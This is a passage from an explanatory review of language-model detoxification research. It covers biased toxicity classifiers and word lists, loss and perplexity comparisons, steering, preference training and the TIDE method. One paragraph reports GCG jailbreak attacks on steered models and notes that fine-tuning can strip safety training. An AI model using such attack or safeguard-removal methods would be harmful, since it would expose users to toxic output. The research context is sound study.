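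Any detoxification method that relies on such labels can inherit the bias. Both kinds of filter discard harmless text that contains the suspect words, and GeDi and PPLM steer the model away from those words. Further training on "non-toxic" comments gives the model few examples of AAE, because annotators have labelled too much of it toxic. Stronger detoxification makes these effects worse.

### The word list behind C4

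Filtering with a word list can have a similar effect without any classifier. C4's list, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words, includes "sex" as well as slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version that was not filtered with the list.

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share removed by the word list |
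|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-Aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in AAE. The word list accounts for little of this scarcity. If it removed 42% of the AAE documents, AAE made up only about 0.11% of the corpus before filtering. Either web pages in AAE are very rare, or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets, misses many of them.

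The list was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents by subject and found that only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. The others included medical, scientific, legal and political texts. They also read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

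### Four methods tested on tweets

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that returned the least toxic of ten continuations. All four methods used news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset as training data.

The researchers then measured perplexity on several sets of tweets. The AAE and WAE tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, so a difference in subject can't explain a difference in perplexity between the dialects. Another set contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". The researchers used Perspective to separate toxic tweets from harmless ones.

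Perplexity rose on toxic tweets, as intended, and less on harmless WAE tweets. It rose disproportionately on harmless tweets that were written in AAE or named minorities. With PPLM, for example, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that named minorities. These are increases of about 0.74 and 1.46 in loss per token.

The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on WAE tweets. With GeDi, this ratio rose to nearly 400 as the researchers increased the method's strength. This is partly because GeDi's strength is an exponent. The loss gap between the dialects grows roughly in proportion to the strength, so the perplexity ratio grows exponentially, and even a small bias in the classifier can produce an enormous ratio at high strength. The loss gap grew from about 1.1 to 6.0 per token, which is still very large.

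Such strengths are not unusual for GeDi. Krause and colleagues use 30 by default. At that setting, perplexity on the tweets was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 to compare GeDi with the other methods.

Biased labels may not explain the whole difference. The four methods were trained on news comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains part of the increase in perplexity on WAE tweets. The mismatch might also affect AAE more than WAE if AAE is rarer in news comments. Further training on a random sample of the same comments, toxic and non-toxic, would have helped separate the two explanations, but they report no such test.

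They also tested the quality of the text the models generated. They took the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and had the models add 30 tokens to each. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose the better one on toxicity, topic, fluency and style.

All the detoxified versions were less toxic than GPT-2. But more than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and they rated every method except further training less fluent. The results were worse for prompts in African American English (AAE) on all the quality measures, especially relevance to the topic. On that measure, the annotators preferred GeDi's continuation half as often after AAE prompts as after prompts in White-Aligned English (WAE).

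In one pair of prompts, the narrator walks up to a man who is disrespecting a woman. PPLM continued the WAE version with "in order to get him to leave me alone", which fits the story, but continued the AAE version with text about being in heaven and about someone from Michigan. GeDi's continuation of the AAE version began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Plain GPT-2 also did badly on the AAE version, producing an incoherent and vulgar sentence.

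The paper doesn't report how many comparisons each method received. With only 50 prompts per dialect, the differences between individual methods may be unreliable. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appeared with all four methods and is consistent with the perplexities.

### Why the two groups of raters disagreed

The raters in the DeepMind study saw almost no loss of quality after detoxification. One reason for the different result is that they judged each text separately, on questions such as whether it was comprehensible, while Xu and colleagues' raters had to choose between two texts.

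Suppose plain GPT-2's continuation is slightly better than the detoxified model's in 80 of 100 pairs, but all 200 texts are comprehensible. If raters judge the texts one at a time, both models get a perfect score. If they compare the texts in pairs, the detoxified model loses 80 to 20. Welbl and colleagues similarly note that comparing texts for toxicity can magnify small differences between texts that are already harmless. Comparisons are better for detecting small losses of quality, but they don't show how large those losses are.

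The prompts also differed. The DeepMind team's published quality ratings cover only continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, whose web text resembles the model's training data. Half of Xu and colleagues' prompts were in a dialect that is rare in such data. But dialect can't be the whole explanation, because their raters also saw damage after WAE prompts.

A third reason is that some of the interventions were probably harsher. GeDi at its default strength changes token probabilities drastically, while the model trained on DeepMind's filtered data still learned from 78 million ordinary web documents. The DeepMind team also discarded PPLM's most repetitive texts before the raters saw them. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

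### Loss gaps in the DeepMind models

Welbl and colleagues looked for the same bias in their training-set filters using the loss gap, which is the filtered model's loss minus the unmodified model's loss on the same text. The subtraction corrects for some text being harder to predict even without filtering. They measured topic coverage on 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, and dialect coverage on AAE and WAE tweets.

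| Text | Loss of the unmodified model | Effect of training-set filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 3.412 | Smaller rise in loss |
| Female actors | 3.414 | Larger rise in loss |
| European Americans | 3.68 | Smallest rise of the four ethnic groups |
| Hispanic Americans | 3.46 | Largest rise of the four ethnic groups |
| WAE tweets | 4.77 | Smaller rise in loss |
| AAE tweets | 5.53 | Larger rise in loss |

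Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, and among the four ethnic groups, its loss was lowest on sentences about Hispanic Americans. Filtering created a gap between male and female actors and raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans. Filtering therefore introduced these biases rather than amplifying existing ones.

The unmodified model was already biased against AAE, and filtering increased the bias. Its losses correspond to perplexities of about 250 on AAE tweets and 120 on WAE tweets. Welbl and colleagues attribute this difference to the scarcity of AAE in C4.

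The objection about news comments applies less to these results, because the filtered models were trained on the same kind of web text as the unmodified one. Most people would also consider the text in these tests harmless, at least the Wikipedia sentences. The gaps in loss may understate the damage, because even a near-total ban on a subject can leave the loss almost unchanged.

### Identity words among flagged continuations

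Welbl and colleagues also checked how often continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 mentioned particular groups. In the unmodified model's output, 4.1% of these flagged continuations contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all continuations. With the strictest filter on the training data, the share of flagged continuations containing "gay" rose to 30.2%, and the share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

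The share of flagged texts containing "gay" can rise after filtering even if the model doesn't write the word more often. Suppose the unmodified model produces 1,000 flagged texts, 41 of them with the word, and the filtered model produces 100, 30 of them with the word. The number of flagged texts with "gay" has then fallen by about a quarter, and the number without it by 93%. Filtering removes most of the clear abuse, so texts that Perspective may have flagged because of an identity word make up a larger share of what remains.

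One of the researchers read a random sample of 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic and 34% to be unclear. This is one person's rough estimate, but it suggests that trying to eliminate the remaining flags would remove a lot of harmless text about gay people along with the abuse.

### Prompts in African-American English

A model often continues a prompt in the same style, so a classifier that is biased against AAE may also give higher scores to continuations of AAE prompts. Welbl and colleagues tested this with tweets in the two dialects as prompts. Perspective scored 25 continuations of each, and people rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The human figures are average ratings from 0 to 1, with standard errors in brackets.

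| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Unmodified | Human toxicity rating | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest training filter | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Strictest training filter | Human toxicity rating | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective gave both models' text higher toxicity scores after AAE prompts. The human raters found about the same level of toxicity for both dialects, which Welbl and colleagues take as further evidence of the limits of automatic scores.

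The disagreement is weaker than it looks, because toxicity probability exaggerates small differences. If every prompt had the same toxic rate, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 over 25 continuations would mean that only 5.0% and 3.5% of continuations were toxic. The human study used 100 texts per dialect, too few to reliably detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points. For the unmodified model, the standard error of the difference between the study's two averages is about 4.5 points. The human ratings are therefore compatible both with equal toxicity and with a difference as large as the one Perspective found.

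The human ratings could also be biased. The DeepMind team didn't tell its raters about dialect, and it notes that some of them may not have known that African Americans reclaim certain offensive terms. Even so, filtering lowered the toxicity of continuations of AAE prompts, as measured by both Perspective and the raters.

### Filters and safety classifiers in 2026

The systems that developers use now are different, but some of them also seem to flag certain groups more often. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are language models that classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. They ran them on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The filters were the word list behind C4, a list of slurs called Hatebase, and two classifiers, one from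 the Dolma training corpus and one called HateBERT. These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
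| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Four of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those that mentioned cisgender people. The same four also flagged sentences that mentioned women more often than those that mentioned men. The Dolma classifier, which was trained on Jigsaw's labels, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

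The percentages are so high because, according to the paper, this part of the audit covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. That makes the ratios hard to interpret. For example, a word list might flag 500 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag another 500 sentences about the first group but only 150 about the second, the word list's share of the flagged sentences is 50% for the first group and 77% for the second. The list would seem biased against the second group although it flagged both at the same rate.

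The guardrails were not used to choose the sentences, but the selection may still affect their results. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agree fairly well with the word list (kappa of about 0.5 for each), so if the sample of transgender mentions contains more sexual vocabulary, they will flag more of it. Comparing the groups on all the sentences, including those that no filter flagged, would show how much of the difference is real.

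The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If at least one of the four filters had flagged each sentence, their rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions, they add up to only 77%.

The results for regions are even more extreme. The word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Llama Guard's rate for the other regions together was 26.2%. Flag rates above 95% would be surprising for varied text about a whole region. They may come from a few pages, such as sexual advertisements that repeat the same phrases. The confidence intervals for the flag rates treat each sentence as independent, so they would be far too narrow if many sentences came from the same page.

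Llama Guard flagged mentions of Western Asians about as often as mentions of Western Europeans (7.5% and 6.5%), so the regional results don't show a simple bias against non-Western groups either.

Stranisci and colleagues also had annotators judge 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of what guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, apparently from a review, describes an African-American drag queen as a probable stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

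Those percentages don't show that nine out of ten flags are wrong in general. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so at least one system must be wrong about each of these. Only two annotators, both linguistics students, judged the sentences, and they agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.46). They were also asked whether they would remove each text, which isn't the same as whether it is toxic. By a rough calculation from their agreement figures, each would have removed only about 17% of the whole sample, so they would have kept most of the sentences whether or not a system had flagged them.

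Many of the readers' reasons for keeping text had nothing to do with minorities. The most common was that the text contained practical information (76 sentences), followed by political viewpoints (54) and the representation of a group (37). The audit is good evidence that these systems flag a lot of text that some readers would keep, but weaker evidence about which groups are most affected.

### Queer slang and quality filters

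A study of queer slang suggests that toxicity filters may not be the main problem for every kind of minority language. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected sentences containing such slang from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. Their public dataset contains 3,405 sentences that annotators judged harmless.

The Dolma classifier scored 7.8% of these sentences above 0.5 for toxicity, and a version of HateBERT trained on the ToxiGen dataset scored 31.2% above 0.5. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but so did some terms that aren't slurs, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Many of these terms come from African-American and Latine drag communities.

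The researchers also measured how well language models with up to a billion parameters predicted the sentences. They used bits per byte, the loss per byte of text instead of per token, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. Models trained on 25 different mixtures of data all predicted slang from Black, African-American and Latine communities less accurately than slang with no particular ethnic origin.

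To find out why, Veloso and colleagues looked at one model trained on the Dolma corpus. For each slang term, they compared the model's bits per byte with the scores that Dolma's toxicity and quality filters gave to the sentences. Higher quality scores correlated significantly with better prediction of a term, but toxicity scores had no significant correlation. They suggest that quality filters might be responsible for the lack of queer slang in training data.

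This is plausible, since quality filters often favour text that resembles books or Wikipedia. But the evidence is a correlation in a single small model. Informal wording and unusual spelling could lower a sentence's quality score and also make the sentence hard to predict, even if the filter had no effect. Training the same model with and without the quality filter would test this properly.

The result also doesn't contradict the DeepMind findings, because the effect depends on how strict the toxicity filter is. A filter that flags 8% of queer slang can't reduce coverage of it much, while the DeepMind team's strictest filter removed 78% of its corpus.

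### Attempts to correct the bias

Better annotation is one possible remedy. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues made them aware that it was in AAE. However, this requires new labels, which are expensive.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could correct a classifier without new labels. One method trains the classifier together with a second model that receives only the tweet's estimated dialect. The second model captures whatever the dialect alone predicts, so the classifier gains little by learning the same pattern. They then discard the second model. Another trains the classifier only on the third of the examples for which an earlier model was least confident of the correct label. The easier examples are more likely to be ones that a model can get right from a single word.

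The researchers compared these methods with changing the labels. GPT-3 rewrote AAE tweets in WAE, and if a classifier rated the WAE version of a tweet labelled toxic as harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

The last three columns below come from a separate set of 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

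| Classifier | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | African-American authors' tweets flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Trained with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained on the hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Trained on changed labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

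Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on AAE but hardly changed the gap between authors. Changing the labels worked best, reducing the gap by about a third. It lowered the F1 score only from 92.3 to 91.6, and even that drop may be misleading because the test labels contain the same bias. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, since GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and may add toxic language. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the data.

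Bias against identity words was easier to correct than bias against dialect. The original classifier flagged 10.2% of harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and training on the hardest third of the data lowered this to 6.3% with no loss of accuracy. But correcting one bias can worsen another. When Zhou and colleagues used the second-model method to make the classifier rely less on swear words, it flagged 44% of harmless tweets with swearing, down from 65%. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, and the false positive rate for tweets with identity words rose to 14%.

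Later work still focuses on words. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) presents a method that uses a list of toxic terms to reduce a classifier's reliance on particular words. The method's developers warn that an incomplete list could create new bias, and they didn't test the method on dialects such as AAE.

None of these experiments used the corrected classifier to detoxify a language model. Training-set filters often use very low thresholds, so a correction that reduces false positives at 0.5 might do little to stop them from removing harmless AAE documents that score 0.1 or 0.2.

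A developer can also try to repair the language model itself by training it on the kind of text it lacks. Veloso and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 80% of their slang sentences and tested it on the rest. Its bits per byte fell from 1.61 to 1.34, and it scored lower on a benchmark of anti-queer bias. Because they split the sentences at random, the same slang terms could appear in both parts, so the model may have learned those terms without getting better at queer slang in general.

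The kind of text probably matters as well as the amount. Among the 25 models trained on different mixtures of data, those that predicted queer slang better tended to be slightly more biased against queer people. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that much of the web text that mentions queer people is hostile or written by outsiders.

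## Whether less toxicity must cost quality

Most of the detoxification methods made some harmless text less likely along with the toxic text. This loss of quality may be unavoidable, or it may come from flaws in the methods. Working out how much a perfect method would reduce quality helps to separate these two possibilities.

### The cost of perfect detoxification

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's output is toxic, and that a perfect detoxifier removes exactly those texts. The probabilities of the remaining texts add up to 1 − *p*, so dividing each of them by 1 − *p* makes them add up to 1 again. For a harmless text *x* of *n* tokens,

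$$P_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{1-p}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = L + \frac{\ln(1-p)}{n}.$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the loss falls. Welbl and colleagues used this formula for output filtering, with a filter that accepts every harmless text and no toxic ones.

If a model's output matched C4 and Perspective's scores were right, *p*, the probability of toxic output, would be about 0.006. Removing the toxic texts would make every harmless text 0.6% more probable and lower the loss on a 100-token harmless text by 0.00006 per token, an improvement too small to measure. The gain is larger after a prompt that leads to abuse half the time. There *p* is 0.5, so every harmless continuation becomes twice as probable, and the loss on a 20-token harmless continuation falls by 0.035 per token.

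Loss rises only on toxic text. If the detoxifier cuts the probability of each toxic text to a hundred-millionth of its original value, the loss on that text, summed over its tokens, rises by 18.4. On a test set in which 0.6% of the documents are toxic, the average rise is about 0.10 per document, or 0.0003 per token if the documents have 400 tokens. The strictest training filter in the DeepMind study raised the loss by 0.29 per token, about a thousand times as much.

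Some models do need to handle toxic text, though. A translation model has to translate a threatening letter as a threat, and a program that transcribes court hearings has to write down what the defendant shouted. A moderation tool has to recognise abuse but doesn't have to write it.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, a method meant to teach models to recognise toxic text without teaching them to write it. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token. SLUNG keeps toxic passages in the training text but avoids rewarding the model for predicting them. The model still has to predict the harmless words that follow, such as a reply to an insult, and it can do that better if it has understood the insult. Models trained this way recognised toxic content better without producing more of it. A moderation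 tool may therefore be able to improve without producing more abuse, but SLUNG wouldn't obviously help with translation, which can require writing the insult.

People also disagree about which texts are toxic. The raters in the DeepMind study often did, so a detoxifier that matched one rater's judgments exactly would make mistakes by another's standards.

### Where the actual cost comes from

If perfect detoxification does not reduce quality on harmless text, the losses that researchers measured there must have other causes, likely classifier errors, knowledge lost with the discarded text, and overlap between toxicity and other concepts inside the network.

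The evidence is strongest for classifier errors. Welbl and colleagues tested output filters on Wikipedia sentences, which contain hardly any abuse, so almost every rejection is an error. Most of the rise in loss came from requiring near certainty that a text was harmless. The upper limits on the rise are 0.21 to 0.30 with a cutoff of 0.01, but 0.01 or less with a cutoff of 0.2. Each rejected sentence adds 18.4 to the total loss in this calculation, so if the average sentence has 25 tokens, the classifier rejected 30% to 40% of the sentences at the 0.01 cutoff and about 1% at the 0.2 cutoff.

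When a developer filters the training data, each of these errors also discards knowledge. The strictest filter in the DeepMind study deleted 78% of C4, while a perfect one would have deleted 0.6%. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at recognising abuse. A model trained with a perfect filter would also lose practice at this, but it might lose little else.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same number of tokens but with different shares of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%. In a related comparison, the average over eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. The toxic posts apparently added little to the models' general knowledge and did little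 damage.

A filter can also remove only part of a document. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour, to find the individual tokens that make a model toxic. Training then suppresses the effect of those tokens, so an encyclopaedia article that quotes a slur could in principle stay in the corpus. Toxicity fell to as little as a tenth of the unmodified model's, and a much smaller model could find the tokens.

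Concepts also overlap inside the network, and a better classifier wouldn't solve that problem. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles. If the directions for toxicity and for some harmless concept have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations by 10 along the toxicity direction also moves them by 3 along the harmless one.

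Duan and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 and a small Qwen3 model that toxicity is hard to remove without touching parts of the network that have other uses. They switched off the 500 vectors in each model's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) that were most closely associated with toxicity. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. Other vectors that looked harmless individually could still combine to produce toxic words. This problem affects steering and weight editing, but not output filters, which leave the network unchanged.

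Welbl and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if researchers can build less biased classifiers. That seems right for both kinds of filter, because classifier errors cause most of the damage there. Better classifiers would help less with overlap, or with a model's need to see some abuse to recognise it.

### How to compare methods on two scales

A method may lower toxicity more than another simply because it does more damage to the model's quality. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, point out that toxicity and perplexity scores can't be added together, because toxicity runs from 0 to 1 while perplexity has no upper limit. Instead, one can compare the methods' toxicity at equal quality, or their quality at equal toxicity.

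Most methods have a strength setting, so researchers can run each method at several strengths and compare their toxicity where quality is equal. If no two points match exactly, a straight line between neighbouring points gives a rough estimate. Sometimes one method has lower toxicity and worse quality than the other at every setting. Which is better then depends on how much quality a given reduction in toxicity is worth.

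Comparing the quality of different model families by perplexity can give different results depending on which model does the scoring, because a model tends to assign lower perplexity to text from its own family. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's text with a larger model of the same family, Llama 3.1-8B had a lower perplexity than Qwen3-4B (3.54 against 4.28). When they scored all the text with Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1-8B had the higher perplexity (4.46 against 4.09).

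### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues proposed improving the trade-off by training on more toxic text and removing the toxicity later. They expected a model that had seen plenty of toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly, so that steering could target it without disturbing other concepts.

They first tested the idea on a toy network. Its activations had only four dimensions, but it had to learn 12 patterns, four from each of three random sequence generators. The researchers defined a pattern's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other pattern. Even with the best possible arrangement, the average couldn't be below

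$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11\times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

for *N* = 12 patterns in *M* = 4 dimensions. In practice it was about 0.8. When one generator supplied less data than the others, its patterns were more entangled, and adding data brought them down towards that average. The toy result therefore suggests that rarity makes a concept harder to isolate. It doesn't show that an abundant concept becomes unusually easy to isolate.

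The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open design with a billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text constant, added 4chan posts in five-point steps from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice. Linear classifiers detected toxicity from the activations about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% version than in the clean one. The 25% version also had more attention heads whose activations were especially useful for detecting toxicity. The researchers didn't measure entanglement in these models, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

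They steered 30 attention heads in each model at three strengths and scored the continuations of 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. Steering worked best on the model with 10% toxic data. The toxicity scores below are Perspective scores from 0 to 100, and the loss is on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Loss | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
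| Clean | None | 2.60 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Clean | Weak | 2.63 | 24.8 | 36.3 |
| Clean | Medium | 2.72 | 20.4 | 28.3 |
| Clean | Strong | 2.88 | 13.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% toxic | None | 2.62 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 2.65 | 20.1 | 16.3 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 2.85 | 14.3 | 8.2 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 3.23 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

At every steering strength, the model trained with toxic data had lower toxicity scores than the clean model. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, so comparing the two at equal strength isn't fair.

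At a loss of about 2.64, the model with toxic data still does better on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 20.1 against the clean model's 24.8. At about 2.86, the clean model does better, with 13.3 against 14.3, but its loss is slightly higher. A straight line between the clean model's medium and strong settings gives about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, which is practically a tie with 14.3. So on this benchmark, the toxic data helps with mild steering and makes no clear difference with strong steering.

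On ToxiGen the advantage stays large, with 16.3 against 36.3 at the lower loss and 8.2 against 19.8 at the higher one. ToxiGen's toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, and a model may learn a lot about that kind of abuse from 4chan posts. The researchers also used ToxiGen texts to find which heads represented toxicity. If the steering directions came from the same texts, they should work better on ToxiGen.

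The two models are easier to compare when given a plain instruction to be respectful, because both then had a loss of 2.62. The instruction lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8 for the model trained with toxic data, but only from 31.2 to 31.0 for the model trained on clean data. Training with toxic data apparently made the model better at distinguishing what to avoid.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful text. With strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeded against the model with toxic data and 46% against the clean one. That difference of 15 attacks could easily be chance. The model with toxic data also had a much higher loss (3.23 against 2.88), and a badly damaged model may fail to comply with a harmful request because it writes poorly.

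No one has shown that these results hold for larger models, or for toxic text from other sources. All the toxicity scores come from Perspective, without human ratings. The words closest to the models' toxicity directions include names of groups, such as "Gay" in the clean model and "Jew" in the one trained with 25% 4chan data. Steering away from such a direction could reduce harmless mentions of these groups, which would improve the toxicity score.

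### Preference training

Preference training doesn't need a toxicity classifier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of it, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{P(y^{+})}{P_0(y^{+})}-\ln\frac{P(y^{-})}{P_0(y^{-})}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred response, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $P_0$ the model before this training and *P* the model now. At the start both ratios are 1, so the value is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a polite reply and halves that of an insult, the bracket becomes ln 4. With β = 0.1, the value falls to 0.63. The model can keep improving by making insults less likely relative to polite replies. Nothing in the formula directly protects its predictions on other text.

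Li and colleagues applied DPO to their models after fine-tuning them on instructions:

| Share of toxic data | Loss | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.71 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 2.70 | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 2.73 | 13.0 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 2.74 | 13.2 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 2.75 | 16.0 | 29.3 |

The 5% model has lower toxicity on both benchmarks and a slightly lower loss than the clean model, so no interpolation is necessary. With 10% toxic data, the score on RealToxicityPrompts is less than half the clean model's, and the loss is 0.02 higher. These results are better evidence for the proposal than the steering results. Instruction fine-tuning alone made much less difference, with scores between 25.8 and 28.0 whatever the share of toxic data.

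However, DPO hardly detoxified the clean model, which had scored 31.2 before any extra training. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of judgements about helpful answers, so few of them may have concerned abuse. Duan and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs specifically about toxicity. On six models without added 4chan data, the toxicity score fell by 13% to 38%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose on five of the six, by up to 10%. Preference training on such pairs can therefore detoxify an ordinary model too, but usually with some loss of quality. It is an open question whether toxic training data would still help when the pairs are about toxicity.

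The reduction in toxicity also may not last. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO bypasses the mechanism for producing toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can undo safety training unintentionally. This matters more for a model trained partly on 4chan, because removing its safeguards would leave a model that scores 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31.2.

### TIDE

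Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE, slightly changes the prompt's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. The text of the prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

The program makes 8 or 16 random changes to the embeddings, has the model write a continuation for each, and scores these with Perspective. It then estimates which direction lowers toxicity:

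$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here *X* holds the embeddings, $U_i$ is a random change, μ is its size and Φ is the toxicity score of the resulting continuation. A change that raises toxicity shifts the average in its own direction, so the program steps in the direction opposite to the average. It repeats this until the score is below 0.5, which usually takes one to three steps.

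TIDE was tested on 1,199 particularly difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares it with RAD, which adjusts next-token probabilities using a small model trained to score text for toxicity. For each model, the table shows the RAD setting whose perplexity is closest to TIDE's. Toxicity is the highest score among three continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. The perplexity of the generated text is in brackets.

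| Model | Unmodified | RAD | TIDE | RAD, scored by Detoxify | TIDE, scored by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 (3.54) | 0.194 (5.19) | 0.184 (5.21) | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 (4.28) | 0.275 (4.41) | 0.144 (4.20) | 0.237 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 (3.36) | 0.206 (4.31) | 0.151 (4.57) | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 (4.13) | 0.209 (5.50) | 0.156 (5.53) | 0.121 | 0.114 |

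On Qwen3, TIDE is clearly better than RAD, with about half the toxicity and lower perplexity. On Llama, the two are nearly tied. On GPT-2, TIDE leads by 0.053 when toxicity is scored with Perspective, but by only 0.007 with Detoxify. TIDE had direct access to Perspective's scores during its search, so part of its lead may come from fitting that classifier. Detoxify is a useful check, but it was also trained on Jigsaw's labels.

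TIDE's toxicity probability on GPT-2 is 0.003, compared with 0.120 for RAD. A result near zero is expected, because TIDE keeps searching until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the evaluation counts continuations that Perspective scores above 0.5.

These tests used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most probable token. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, TIDE had lower toxicity than RAD's strongest tested setting on GPT-2 (0.324 against 0.366) but higher perplexity (13.98 against 12.22). The unmodified model's perplexity was 7.66.

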